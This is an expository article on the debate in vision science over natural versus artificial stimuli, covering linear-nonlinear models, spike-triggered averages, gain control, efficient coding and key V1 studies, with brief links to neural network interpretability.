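# Natural versus artificial stimuli in sensory neuroscience, and the same choice in neural network interpretability

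## Neurons, network units and the stimuli used to study them

Sensory neuroscience is the study of how nerve cells, or neurons, respond to light, sound and other physical stimuli. In a typical vision experiment, a researcher places an electrode near a neuron, shows the animal a series of images, and records the electrical pulses, or spikes, that the neuron fires. Vision scientists have long disagreed about how to choose the images. Some prefer photographs and films, because visual systems evolved to process real scenes. Others prefer artificial patterns such as stripes, spots and random noise, because these let them control exactly what changes from one image to the next. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, ranks this choice among the most "persistently and passionately debated" matters in experimental design.

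Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained artificial neural network compute, face a similar choice. The unit they study may be an artificial neuron, a channel (a set of artificial neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image), or a feature that a separate algorithm has extracted from the network's activity. Instead of a firing rate, a unit has an activation, a number that the network computes from its input. To explain a unit, researchers either search a dataset for the items that activate it most or use an algorithm to construct an image that activates it strongly.

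### What it means to characterize a neuron or unit

Characterizing a neuron or a network unit means describing the function that maps stimulus to response, where the response is a firing rate for a neuron and an activation for a unit. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) set a demanding standard in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*: scientists know what the visual system does once they can predict its response to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. A description can meet this standard without mentioning the cell's chemistry or wiring. The problem is a little different for a network unit, because anyone with the network can compute the unit's exact activation for any input. The researcher still needs a description short enough to understand.

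The direct method of presenting every possible stimulus and recording every response fails even for tiny images. Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, gives the example of a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which each pixel takes one of 10 grey levels. There are 10^100 such images, which is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A full day of recording at ten images a second would cover 864,000 of them. The number of possible images on a 600 by 800 pixel colour monitor has more than three million digits, and films add still more.

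Every experiment therefore uses a small sample of stimuli, the stimulus ensemble, and relies on assumptions to extend the results to stimuli outside it. Victor describes how these assumptions reduce the number of measurements needed. The experimenter first assumes that only a limited part of the visual field and only the recent past affect the neuron, and then assumes a form for the function. If the function is linear, the response to two patterns shown together equals the sum of the responses to each pattern alone, so the experimenter can test each pixel separately and the patch needs only 100 measurements.

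The test patterns can be stripes instead of single pixels, because any image is also a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The two sets work equally well in theory, but a tiny, brief flash may have to be very bright to produce a measurable response, and strong stimuli are the most likely to violate the assumption of linearity. Stripes that vary smoothly are less likely to violate it.

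### Receptive fields and the linear-nonlinear model

The receptive field of a neuron is the region and pattern of input to which it responds. Researchers often write it as a set of weights, one for each pixel. The weight is positive where light raises the response and negative where darkness raises it. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model turns these weights into a prediction:

r = f(w · x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, measured as differences from the average grey, and w is the list of weights. The product w · x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and f is a fixed curve that converts this sum into a firing rate r. For a film, x also includes recent frames, each with its own weights.

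A model neuron might weight three pixels by −1, 2 and −1, add the results, and apply a function f that replaces negative sums with zero. A bright line on the middle pixel (0, 1, 0) gives a sum of 2, and the neuron fires. Uniform light (1, 1, 1) gives 0. A dark line (0, −1, 0) gives −2, which f turns into 0. Models include a function like f because real firing rates have limits. They cannot fall below zero, and they have a maximum because a neuron needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike. A weighted sum followed by such a function is called a linear-nonlinear (LN) model. Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal encoding of natural scenes*, call it perhaps the most widely used model of how neurons respond to stimuli.

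To fit the model, a researcher has to find w. The simplest way is the spike-triggered average, the mean of the stimuli that came just before a spike:

STA = (1/N) (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

where x₁ to x_N are the stimuli that preceded each of N spikes. Suppose that only one pixel influences the neuron and that light on it raises the firing rate. The images that preceded spikes will tend to be bright at that pixel. At every other pixel, bright and dark values will cancel, and the average will show the one pixel that matters.

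Averaging cancels out the other pixels only if they vary independently of the one that affects the response, so researchers use white noise, a random stimulus whose values are uncorrelated across space and time. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together, so the average would also give weight to pixels that have no influence.

*Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) states that the average of the images that preceded spikes lies along the direction of w if the stimulus distribution is spherically symmetric, meaning that it has the same shape in every direction from its centre. If each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, all images with the same weighted sum lie on a flat sheet at right angles to w, and the LN model gives them the same response. Spherical symmetry spreads the points on each sheet evenly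 around the line through w, so their mean lies on that line, and so does the mean of all the images that preceded spikes. Gaussian white noise, which draws every pixel from the same bell curve, has this symmetry. Even small departures from it matter. In a simulation with two stimulus dimensions, Meyer and colleagues changed the distribution along one axis from a bell curve to a flat one, and the average no longer pointed along the true weights.

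Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, stressed that the method is practical for recording from many neurons at once, because the experimenter does not have to tailor the stimulus to any one of them. The method can also be used on artificial networks. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* used 100,000 white-noise images to estimate the receptive fields of cells in a simulated visual cortex.

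In one example, Carandini and colleagues fitted an LN model to 100 seconds of a guinea pig retinal cell's responses to white noise, then tested it on new noise with the same average brightness and contrast. The model captured 81% of the variance in the cell's firing rate. This is a good result for such a simple model, but it comes from one cell and from a test that closely resembled the training.

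### Stages of the visual system

That guinea pig cell is at the first of several stages that visual signals pass through. Six of these stages come up repeatedly in the debate over stimuli.

- The retina is the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. Its photoreceptors pass signals through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve.
- The lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) is a relay deep in the brain between the retina and the cortex. Its receptive fields resemble those of the ganglion cells, with a centre and a surround that act against each other.
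- V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage, and many of its neurons respond best to edges or bars of a particular orientation.
- V2 is the next cortical area and takes most of its input from V1.
- V4 lies further along and contains many neurons that are selective for curved shapes, textures or colours.
- Inferotemporal cortex is a late stage that supports the recognition of objects, and some of its neurons respond mainly to complex things such as faces.

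Researchers divide V1 cells into simple and complex cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who first described simple cells in the cat in 1959, gave four criteria for a simple cell. Its receptive field divides into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions; effects add up within each region; excitatory and inhibitory regions oppose each other; and a map of the regions predicts the response to spots of various shapes. A cell that fails any of these criteria is complex. According to Carandini and colleagues, researchers who follow these definitions find the two classes in roughly equal numbers.

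An LN model with one set of weights suits a simple cell. The standard model of a complex cell has two sets of weights, shifted relative to each other, and adds the squares of the two weighted sums. Squaring removes the sign, so the cell responds the same way to a pattern and its photographic negative. The spike-triggered average therefore fails, because a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place both precede spikes and cancel in the mean. Researchers can still recover the weights from white noise by examining how the stimuli before spikes vary, not just their mean, but this method is more demanding. A single weighted sum describes processing stages less well the further they are from the eye.

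### How researchers score predictions

No description of a neuron is exactly right, so researchers judge a description by how well it predicts responses to stimuli that were not used to fit it. One common score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses over time, which runs from −1 to 1. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so a model that predicts twice the measured firing rate at every moment still scores 1.

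The share of variance explained is stricter:

R² = (variance of the response − mean squared error) / variance of the response

This score is hard to interpret for neurons because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same stimulus. No model of the stimulus can predict this variation, so even a perfect model scores below 1, and scores for noisy and reliable cells are not comparable. Dividing by the explainable variance, the part of the variance that the stimulus controls, corrects for this.

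Meyer and colleagues show how to estimate the signal and noise in a neuron's responses by repeating a stimulus N times. On average, the variance of a single response over time is signal plus noise. Averaging the N responses first divides the noise by N, so the variance becomes signal plus noise/N. The researcher can then solve these two equations for the signal and the noise. For example, if a single response has a variance of 10 and the average of ten responses has a variance of 5.5, the signal and the noise are each 5. A model whose squared error on single responses is 6 explains 4 of the 10 units of variance, for an R² of 0.4. Since only the 5 units of signal can be explained by any model, this model explains 0.8 of the explainable variance.

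The guinea pig model's 81% falls between these two scores because the researchers compared its predictions with an average over 20 repeats, which removed most of the noise. The correction is normally unnecessary for a unit in an artificial network, because the same input gives the same activation every time, so all the variance is explainable.

### Kinds of stimulus

Natural stimuli are photographs, films or recordings of the world, or samples meant to represent it. One film in the tests that Carandini and colleagues describe came from a camera on the head of a cat roaming through a forest. Parametric stimuli are artificial, and a few controlled quantities define them completely. The most common is the grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes. The experimenter sets its orientation, spacing, contrast and speed, and can vary one while holding the others fixed. Noise stimuli take random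 values, and the experimenter controls only their probabilities. The white noise used for the guinea pig cell was a spot of light that changed to a new random brightness every 10 to 20 milliseconds.

Two further kinds of stimuli require more computation. One kind, naturalistic synthetic stimuli, reproduces chosen statistics of natural stimuli. For example, a texture-synthesis program can measure a set of statistics in a photograph of pebbles, then adjust an image of random noise until its statistics match. The resulting image shows a pebble-like surface but copies no part of the photograph.

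Researchers find optimized stimuli by searching for whatever strongly drives a chosen neuron or unit. Victor cites work in which image generators borrowed from machine vision produced pictures that activate neurons deep in the visual system more strongly than real photographs do. Human observers see naturalistic features in these pictures but cannot name them. In interpretability, the optimized image for a unit is called a feature visualization, and researchers usually compute it by changing an image step by step to raise the unit's activation.

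The other tool of interpretability is the dataset example, or exemplar, which is an item from an existing dataset that strongly activates a unit. Its content resembles that of a natural stimulus, but researchers choose it for the response it produces. By contrast, a neuroscientist who shows an animal a film of a forest has usually chosen the film before recording any responses.

### The statistics of natural images

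Photographs of the world are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they share measurable regularities. The most basic is that nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Kersten removed pixels from images with 16 grey levels and asked people to guess the missing values. A pixel would carry 4 bits of information if all 16 levels were equally likely, but Kersten estimated from the share of correct guesses that it carried about 1.4 bits.

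The power spectrum summarizes these correlations. Any image is a sum of gratings, and the spatial frequency f of a grating is the number of stripes in a given distance. The power at a frequency is the squared strength of the gratings there. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) measured the power spectra of six photographs from England and Greece without buildings or roads. In all six, power fell roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cut the power to a quarter. Six photographs are a small sample, and Field named scenes that would not fit, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Simoncelli and Olshausen nonetheless report that later measurements have given exponents near 2. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports 2.0 ± 0.1 across fifteen patches of a single savanna photograph, even though some patches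 showed smooth sky and others tangled branches.

The exponent of 2 has a special meaning. Gratings of frequency f can have any orientation, so in a two-dimensional image they form a ring of circumference 2πf. With power k/f², where k is a constant, the total between one frequency and n times that frequency is

∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df = 2πk ln n

which does not depend on the starting frequency. Coarse and fine detail carry equal power, and the spectrum keeps its shape when the viewer moves closer or further away. Victor runs the argument in reverse: a person who steps forward into a natural scene sees another natural scene, and 1/f² is the only spectrum that this step leaves unchanged.

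Yet the power spectrum omits most of what makes a picture recognizable. Random noise with a 1/f² spectrum looks like cloudy blotches, without edges or contours, while a photograph whose spectrum has been flattened still has visible lines and edges. Hu and Victor (2016), in *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images*, explain that edges depend on the phases of the gratings, or how their stripes line up with one another. At an edge, gratings of many frequencies line up at the same place. The spectrum gives each grating's strength but not its position. Describing an edge statistically requires relations among three or more pixels at once, and the number of such relations is enormous.

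Experimenters can vary the power spectrum and phases of natural images separately. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* describes one set of images that kept the natural power spectra but had random phases, and another that kept the natural phases but had random amplitudes. Only the second set largely preserved the edges. Victor considers the full mathematical description of natural images still far from complete. Experimenters cannot yet list everything in a photograph that might have driven a neuron, the way they can with a grating.

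## The case for controlled artificial stimuli

If experimenters cannot list everything in a photograph that might drive a neuron, they will struggle to explain its response. Rust and Movshon's *In praise of artifice* (2005) uses this problem to argue for studying V1 with artificial stimuli. They agree that a model of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but they object to using photographs and films as the main tool for finding out what V1 neurons compute, an approach they call "so fraught with difficulty that it is not useful". They recommend building models with simple stimuli and keeping natural scenes for testing them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had recently argued that decades of work with simple stimuli had missed much of what V1 does, and Rust and Movshon reply that physiologists know more than this suggests.

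### The old standard model of V1

Rust and Movshon defend a method in which a physiologist treats the current model of a neuron as a hypothesis, chooses a stimulus for which the model makes a definite prediction, and revises the model if the prediction fails. The physiologist starts with points of light, bars and gratings, and uses more complex stimuli as the model improves.

By about 1985 this work had produced what has been called the old standard model, which combines a model of simple cells with a model of complex cells. The simple-cell model is an LN model whose fixed curve is a threshold. The complex-cell model uses two sets of weights, which physiologists call filters, and sums their squared outputs. The second filter is shifted by a quarter of a stripe cycle from the first. Both models generate spikes at random at the predicted firing rate (a Poisson process).

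A drifting grating shows why physiologists like simple stimuli. As the stripes move past, the output of the first filter rises and falls as A cos ωt, where A depends on the grating's contrast and ω on its speed. The output of the shifted filter is A sin ωt. The simple cell follows the first of these and fires in bursts, one for each bright stripe that passes. For the complex cell the model gives

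(A cos ωt)² + (A sin ωt)² = A²

which does not change with time, so the cell fires steadily. One line of algebra yields two predictions that a physiologist can check in a few seconds of recording. Victor points out another advantage of stimuli that vary as sine waves: a strictly linear system responds only at the frequency of the stimulus, so a response at any multiple of that frequency reveals a nonlinearity at once. If the grating stays in place and flickers, for example, squaring makes the model's complex cell respond at twice the flicker rate.

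Rust and Movshon say the old model gives a reasonable account of how V1 neurons respond to gratings, checkerboards, random-dot textures and even some photographs.

### The five additions

Further experiments exposed failures, and Rust and Movshon collect the repairs into a new standard model with five additions.

The simplest way to extend the old model is to add filters. Jon Touryan, Brian Lau and Yang Dan in 2002, and Rust and Movshon with two colleagues in 2005, presented random stimuli to V1 cells and examined how the patterns that preceded spikes varied. Many cells needed more filters than the old model allowed. The curve that follows the filters may also need a more general shape than a threshold or a squaring function.

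Gain control, the second addition, adjusts a neuron's sensitivity to the stimulus of the moment. One form depends on average brightness, one on local contrast, and one on how the surrounding stimulation changes over time. The evidence for contrast gain control includes a simple experiment with two gratings. The first has the cell's preferred orientation and makes it fire. The second lies at right angles to the first and produces no response alone, yet the response falls when the experimenter superimposes it on the first. A single linear filter cannot do this. If the second grating, x₂, has a weighted sum of zero, then w · (x₁ + x₂) = w · x₁, and the old simple cell should respond as if the second grating were absent. Rust and Movshon cite A. B. Bonds's 1989 recordings from cat cortex for the effect. Models such as David Heeger's of 1992 explain it by division, which in a simplified form is

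r = d / (σ + s)

Here d is the neuron's own drive from its filters, s is the pooled activity of its neighbours, and the constant σ keeps the response finite when s is zero. The second grating raises s without changing d. The same division makes responses level off at high contrast.

Responses also depend on what the animal saw earlier. Lamberto Maffei, Adriana Fiorentini and Silvia Bisti reported in 1973 that cortical neurons respond less after prolonged exposure to a high-contrast grating. Movshon and Peter Lennie found in 1979 that this adaptation is selective for the adapting pattern. The old model has fixed filters and no memory beyond their short time span, so it predicts the same response before and after adaptation.

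A fourth group of experiments concerned the area around the receptive field. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel described cells that respond less to a long bar extending beyond the field than to a short one. In 1972 Colin Blakemore and Elisabeth Tobin studied this kind of inhibition with oriented patterns in the surround. A stimulus there may produce no spikes on its own but still suppress the response to a stimulus in the centre. The new model therefore includes an inhibitory surround.

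The last addition is a realistic account of how a cell generates spikes. In a Poisson process, each spike is independent of the one before it, which ignores a real neuron's recovery time. Poisson spikes and real spikes differ greatly over intervals shorter than about 50 milliseconds, especially at high firing rates.

Rust and Movshon say that physiologists discovered all five with synthetic stimuli "like bars and gratings". That description is a little loose, since the extra filters came from random stimuli and part of the work on spike generation was theoretical. Their more important claim is that none of the five came from natural stimuli. They add that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model could not capture. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody could yet fit the whole model to a cell to test it.

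### Why a poor fit to natural scenes is hard to interpret

Suppose a neuron follows the division formula above, with σ = 1, and two scenes in a film give it the same drive of 10. The first scene has little else in view and s is 1, so the response is 10/2 = 5. The second is full of contrast and s is 9, so the response is 10/10 = 1. An LN model's prediction depends only on the weighted sum, so it must be the same for both scenes. The best prediction is 3, which is wrong by 2 each time. The mean squared error is 4, the variance of the responses is also 4, and R² is therefore zero, even though the filter is exactly right.

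This failure does not identify gain control as the missing part. A busy surround or adaptation to an earlier part of the film could also have lowered the second response. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can keep a grating in the receptive field and change one thing at a time, by adding a second grating on top of it, placing one around it, or showing a strong one beforehand. Rust and Movshon make the same point about a future model that combines every known mechanism and still fails on natural scenes. The failure would show that something was missing, but finding it would again require stimuli designed to test particular hypotheses. They add that it would be foolish to ignore the structure of natural images when designing these stimuli.

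Researchers had hoped to get round this problem by fitting models directly to responses to natural scenes, using extensions of the spike-triggered average. Rust and Movshon argue that these methods are not model-free. The spike-triggered average gives the neuron's weights only if the LN model describes the neuron. The extensions assume a few filters, an instantaneous nonlinearity and Poisson spikes, so they fit a variant of the old standard model. Correcting for the correlations in natural images requires further assumptions about what the neuron computes.

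Rust and Movshon's main example is a 2004 study by Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant, who fitted a model of this kind to V1 responses to natural image sequences. The model captured only a small fraction of the variance. Some researchers took such results as a sign that V1 contains mechanisms that simple stimuli had failed to reveal. Rust and Movshon think it more likely that the models did poorly because they left out gain control, adaptation and the surround, which physiologists already knew about and which natural scenes engage. They admit they cannot prove this, and until someone fits a model that includes all the known mechanisms, we can't tell whether the poor fits are due to those or to unknown ones. This weakens the argument that V1 is poorly understood, but it doesn't show that V1 is well understood.

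They also criticize a less direct use of natural images, in which theorists calculate the filters that would process natural scenes best and compare them with V1. The calculated filters depend on what "best" means. Some theorists look for a code in which few neurons are active at once, others for statistically independent outputs, and nobody knows which goal, if any, the brain satisfies. As of 2005, most of these calculations produced filters like the simple cells of the old model, but few of the features later added to that model.

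### A vision model fitted to photographs

*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019) shows what can go wrong when researchers fit a model to natural images. Its data are human judgements, not neural recordings. The image database TID contains photographs with distortions such as added noise or compression errors, and people have rated how bad each one looks. A model of vision should predict these ratings from the difference between its responses to the original and distorted photographs.

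Their model has four layers, which deal in turn with brightness, local contrast, sensitivity to fine and coarse detail, and V1-like filters at three scales and four orientations. In the last layer, division by neighbouring activity sets each response. Leaving out its sign, the response of filter i is

xᵢ = eᵢ / (bᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the strength of the filter's own output, Hᵢⱼ is how strongly filter j suppresses filter i, and bᵢ is a constant. In the version called Model A, only filters with the same scale and orientation suppress one another. The constants b have about 25,000 entries, which the researchers reduced to 14, one for each band of filters. They fitted the model on one twenty-fifth of the database. According to the companion paper that describes the fitting, *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models*, the correlation with human ratings over the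 whole database reached 0.84. Model A also predicted the ratings better than SSIM, the standard measure of image quality.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested Model A, which had done well on hundreds of distorted photographs, on masking, the tendency of a background to hide a pattern that resembles it. People find fine stripes harder to see on a background of fine stripes than on one of coarse stripes. The researchers gave the model a coarse and a fine test pattern at increasing contrast, on backgrounds with four contrasts and three orientations, and plotted the responses of the filters tuned to each test. The responses correctly grew with contrast and then levelled off, were larger for the coarse pattern, and were reduced by stronger backgrounds. For the fine pattern, however, coarse backgrounds reduced the response as much as fine ones did, which contradicts a basic fact of human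 vision.

Model B, the repaired version, lets filters of different scales and orientations suppress each other. It also has a scaling constant that holds the response to an average input at a chosen level, so that changing one parameter does not upset the balance between coarse and fine filters. With its other settings copied from Model A, it produced the same error. The researchers then adjusted it by hand. They lowered b, most of all for the fine filters, because suppression has little effect when b is large. Raising the suppressing sum from 1 to 5 increases the denominator by only 4% if b is 100, but triples it if b is 1. They also reduced the influence of coarse filters on the others and increased that of fine ones. After these changes, fine backgrounds masked fine patterns more than coarse backgrounds did, the responses to coarse patterns remained correct, and the correlation with the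 human ratings did not change significantly.

Two settings of the model scored about equally well on photographs, but only one got masking right, so the researchers could not have chosen between them using the database alone. They attribute this to the database's lack of a systematic set of patterns on backgrounds of different scales. They suspect that the photographs also covered too small a range of light levels, which may explain why the brightness layer came out almost linear when fitted to the same database, although human brightness perception is strongly nonlinear.

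The experiment is weaker evidence that fitting to photographs must fail. Model A had no suppression between scales for the fitting to adjust, and the researchers never fitted Model B to the database. They tuned it by eye to reproduce a trend, without using measured thresholds. Models fitted to natural stimuli sometimes predict responses to artificial ones correctly. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a model trained only on natural films that reproduced known responses to moving bars. Rust and Movshon hold that natural images should be used only to test models, but Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suggest alternating between natural and artificial stimuli, using natural images to set the main trends and artificial stimuli to correct the details.

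### Higher visual areas

Even Rust and Movshon allow natural stimuli a larger role outside V1. They concede that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin where neurons have complex properties and nobody knows the circuit, as in the higher cortical areas. They cite early recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex as an example. They describe an exploratory phase of discovery, in which experimenters use whatever makes a neuron respond, and a later phase of forming and testing hypotheses, where they firmly place research on V1.

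Victor explains why exploring with noise fails further from the eye. A neuron in V4 or beyond may respond to very few of the possible images, and random noise almost never produces one of them. Natural stimuli are a faster way to find images the neuron responds to.

Movshon restated the case in 2016, in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* symposium. He argued that although vision evolved in the natural world, scientists need not study it with pictures of that world. Synthetic stimuli, he wrote, had given a clear understanding of many visual mechanisms and allowed principled tests of theories. His examples ranged from simple lines and gratings to more complex textures with controlled statistics.

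Other speakers answered his question. Johannes Burge said that the field was full of models that account very well for artificial stimuli but generalize poorly to natural ones. Roland Fleming, who studies why silk looks soft or honey runny, said that only real or photorealistic images produce those impressions. But he hoped that work with such images would eventually lead to simpler stimuli for studying the same questions, a progression similar to Rust and Movshon's two phases.

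### Can anyone fit the new standard model now?

The new standard model of 2005 summarized what physiologists had learned from many different cells, but nobody could measure all its parts in a single cell. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that recording time is short and every added mechanism brings more parameters to estimate. Modellers had therefore kept to cascades of filters without gain control. One solution is to fit many neurons together. Neurons in V1 perform similar computations at different places in the image, so they can share a set of filters, and each neuron needs only its own way of combining them.

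Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, used this approach to fit contrast gain control. Their data came from 166 V1 neurons in two macaques, which viewed natural images and synthetic textures for 60 milliseconds each. The model divides the output of each of its 32 filters by a weighted sum of all the outputs, with weights learned from the recordings. They compared it with an LN model, a three-layer neural network and the same model without division.

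| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| LN model | 16.3% |
| Shared filters, no division | 46.6% |
| Shared filters with division | 49.6% |
| Three-layer network | 52.3% |

Adding a mechanism known from grating experiments closed about half the gap between the filter model and the network. Rust and Movshon's explanation of the poor fits would lead us to expect this kind of improvement. But the improvement was small, and even the network left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained. Cadena and colleagues, who had collected the data, took the poor performance of earlier models as evidence of how little scientists understand V1's nonlinear computations.

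The dispute remains open because the model of Burg and colleagues still does not cover the surround, adaptation or the timing of individual spikes. Other work addresses single parts. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* presents a way to estimate several filters for one cell and tests it in the retina and V1. Obeid and Miller (2025), in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, model the circuit behind surround suppression. "Digital twins" are network models that predict the responses of individual neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes twins of 443 V1 neurons whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average response. These twins take their filters from a network built for computer vision and have no separate parts for gain control or adaptation.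 None of these models combines all five additions in a single recorded cell.

Burg and colleagues also ran the classic two-grating experiment on their fitted model. Its training data contained no gratings, but for a number of neurons the second grating reduced the predicted response, as it does in real cells. In the learned weights, filters with similar orientations suppressed each other most, whereas in the textbook account neighbours of every orientation suppress a neuron equally. Some earlier experiments had found hints of this orientation preference in individual neurons. A version of the model that forced the weights to be equal predicted the recordings less well. Physiologists had needed gratings to discover the mechanism, but recordings made with natural images and textures were enough to revise its description.

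## The case for natural stimuli

Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for progress in understanding sensory processing, focusing on the early visual pathway. Their essay appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* directly before Rust and Movshon's, which took the opposite side. Olshausen and Field had made a longer case for natural stimuli earlier that year in *How close are we to understanding V1?*, the paper Rust and Movshon were answering.

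In a nonlinear system, responses to a reduced set of stimuli do not guarantee a correct prediction for their combinations, as Olshausen argues in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues. Suppose a neuron's response is the product of the brightness at two points, r = x₁x₂. An experimenter who lights one point at a time leaves the other at zero, records no response, and concludes that neither point affects the neuron. Testing pairs of points would reveal the mistake, but a patch of 100 pixels has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a neuron's response may depend on even larger groups.

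Experimenters can't test every combination, so they have to guess which ones matter. Olshausen and Field guess that the nonlinearities important for vision will appear when the animal sees the kind of scene its visual system evolved to handle. Spots and gratings may never engage them. This guess is reasonable, but it is still difficult to work out which part of a scene caused a response.

### Efficient coding

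Efficient coding, a theory of why sensory systems are built as they are, gives natural scenes a larger role. Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961 proposed that a sensory system should pack as much information as possible into its output. The best way for a neuron to respond therefore depends on its usual input. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so if retinal ganglion cells each reported the brightness at one point, most of their spikes would be redundant.

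Take two neighbouring points whose brightness, measured from the average, has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear guess at x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂. A cell that signals only the error in this guess has to cover a much smaller range:

variance of (x₁ − 0.9x₂) = 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19

Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightnesses of neighbouring points, and suppose that in natural scenes the best guess of x₁ from x₂ is 0.9x₂. A cell can then signal only the error, x₁ − 0.9x₂, and no information is lost as long as another cell signals x₂. The weights 1 and −0.9 form a crude receptive field with a centre and an opposing surround. In white noise the correlation between the points is zero, so the best guess of x₁ is zero and there is nothing for the surround to subtract. Explaining why the surround exists therefore requires the statistics of natural scenes.

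Karamanlis and colleagues describe how theorists developed this account. In 1982 Srinivasan and colleagues explained the surround as a prediction of the centre. In the early 1990s Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich calculated which filters would best remove redundancy from natural images. These filters had a centre and a surround, and resembled recorded receptive fields. They also matched measurements of human sensitivity to contrast at different light levels, and their surround weakens in dim light, where the signal is noisier. Noise has the same effect in the example above, where noise of variance 1 in the measurement of x₂ halves its best weight, from 0.9 to 0.45.

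Removing correlations between pairs of pixels is not enough to account for V1, because Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, point out that many important forms of image structure involve more than pairs. Their own theory is sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active for any image. Olshausen, in *What I think the other 85% is doing*, writes an image I as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a neuron's activity aᵢ. The patterns and activities should make this cost small:

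(λ/2) Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image, summed over pixels. The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between the two. When trained on natural images, these models learn patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

Rust and Movshon's objection that nobody knows the brain's goal applies to all these theories, and later work on the retina partly supports it. Karamanlis and colleagues report that changing the assumed noise level can lead to a fundamentally different optimal retina, and that real retinal responses to natural stimuli remain considerably redundant. They also remark that many of these derivations look post hoc, since physiologists knew about the features before the theory derived them. However, *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* describes network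 models of macaque V1 that predicted responses much better with complex-shaped sparse-coding filters than with the classical striped ones. A post hoc account would not by itself provide this improvement in prediction.

Efficient coding matters to the choice of stimuli because it predicts that neurons adapted to natural input may behave differently when that input is missing. Even if the theory is right, experimenters don't have to show animals photographs. Stephen Kuffler described the centre and surround in 1953 using small spots of light, decades before anyone derived them from natural scenes.

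### A test with matched natural and random images

Gidon Felsen, Jon Touryan, Feng Han and Yang Dan tested this prediction in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (2005). They recorded from 36 complex and 14 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats to see whether a cell responds more strongly to its preferred pattern when the pattern is part of a natural image.

The researchers first had to find each cell's preferred patterns. They showed patches of 12 by 12 pixels from natural films, in random order, at 24 patches a second. For simple cells, they computed a spike-triggered average, corrected for the correlations in the images. For complex cells, they looked for patterns along which the images before spikes varied by an unusual amount. Of the 26 complex cells analysed, 17 had a pair of shifted striped patterns, as in the standard model. The other nine had only one preferred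 pattern.

Next, the researchers built random images to match the natural ones. A patch has 144 pixels, so any patch S is a weighted sum of 144 patterns at right angles to one another:

S = c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + c₁₄₄V₁₄₄

They set V₁ and V₂ to the cell's preferred patterns. For each natural image, they kept c₁ and c₂, drew the other weights at random, and scaled these random weights to keep the overall contrast the same. The result looks like noise but contains as much of the preferred patterns as the natural image. The standard model of a complex cell predicts the same response to both.

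To compare the responses, they fitted the curve r = r₀ + βx², where x is the amount of a preferred pattern in the image and β is the cell's sensitivity to it. Across 24 preferred patterns from 14 complex cells, β was higher for natural images (p < 0.0001). An observer who saw only the spikes could also detect the pattern more reliably in natural images. In the 14 simple cells, β did not differ significantly between the two kinds of image.

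Two controls make the result for complex cells more convincing. For some cells, the researchers had matched only one preferred pattern at a time, so the other pattern might have caused the difference. But the difference remained when they kept only images that contained almost none of the other pattern. It also remained in ten more cells whose preferred patterns were found using gratings, which rules out a bias from using natural images to find the patterns.

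Felsen and colleagues then varied the power spectrum and the phases of natural images separately. Images with natural phases and random power keep their edges, and they raised β above its value for matched random images. Images with natural power and random phases produced no significant increase. The edges and contours of natural images therefore seem to cause the higher sensitivity, though these two comparisons used only 11 and 10 preferred patterns, from about half a dozen cells each.

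The mechanism is less certain. Patterns other than the preferred ones may suppress the cell less in natural images, which would mean a smaller s for the same drive d in the gain-control formula r = d/(σ + s). Stripes at right angles to the preferred ones are the best-known source of suppression, but they probably don't explain the effect, because natural and random images contained similar amounts of them. Complex cells may instead have further excitatory patterns that the analysis missed and that tend to occur with the known ones in real scenes. Felsen and colleagues can only suggest that simple cells differ because they lie in different layers of the cortex and have different wiring. The difference between the two groups was also gradual, with the preference for natural images shrinking the more a cell behaved like a simple cell.

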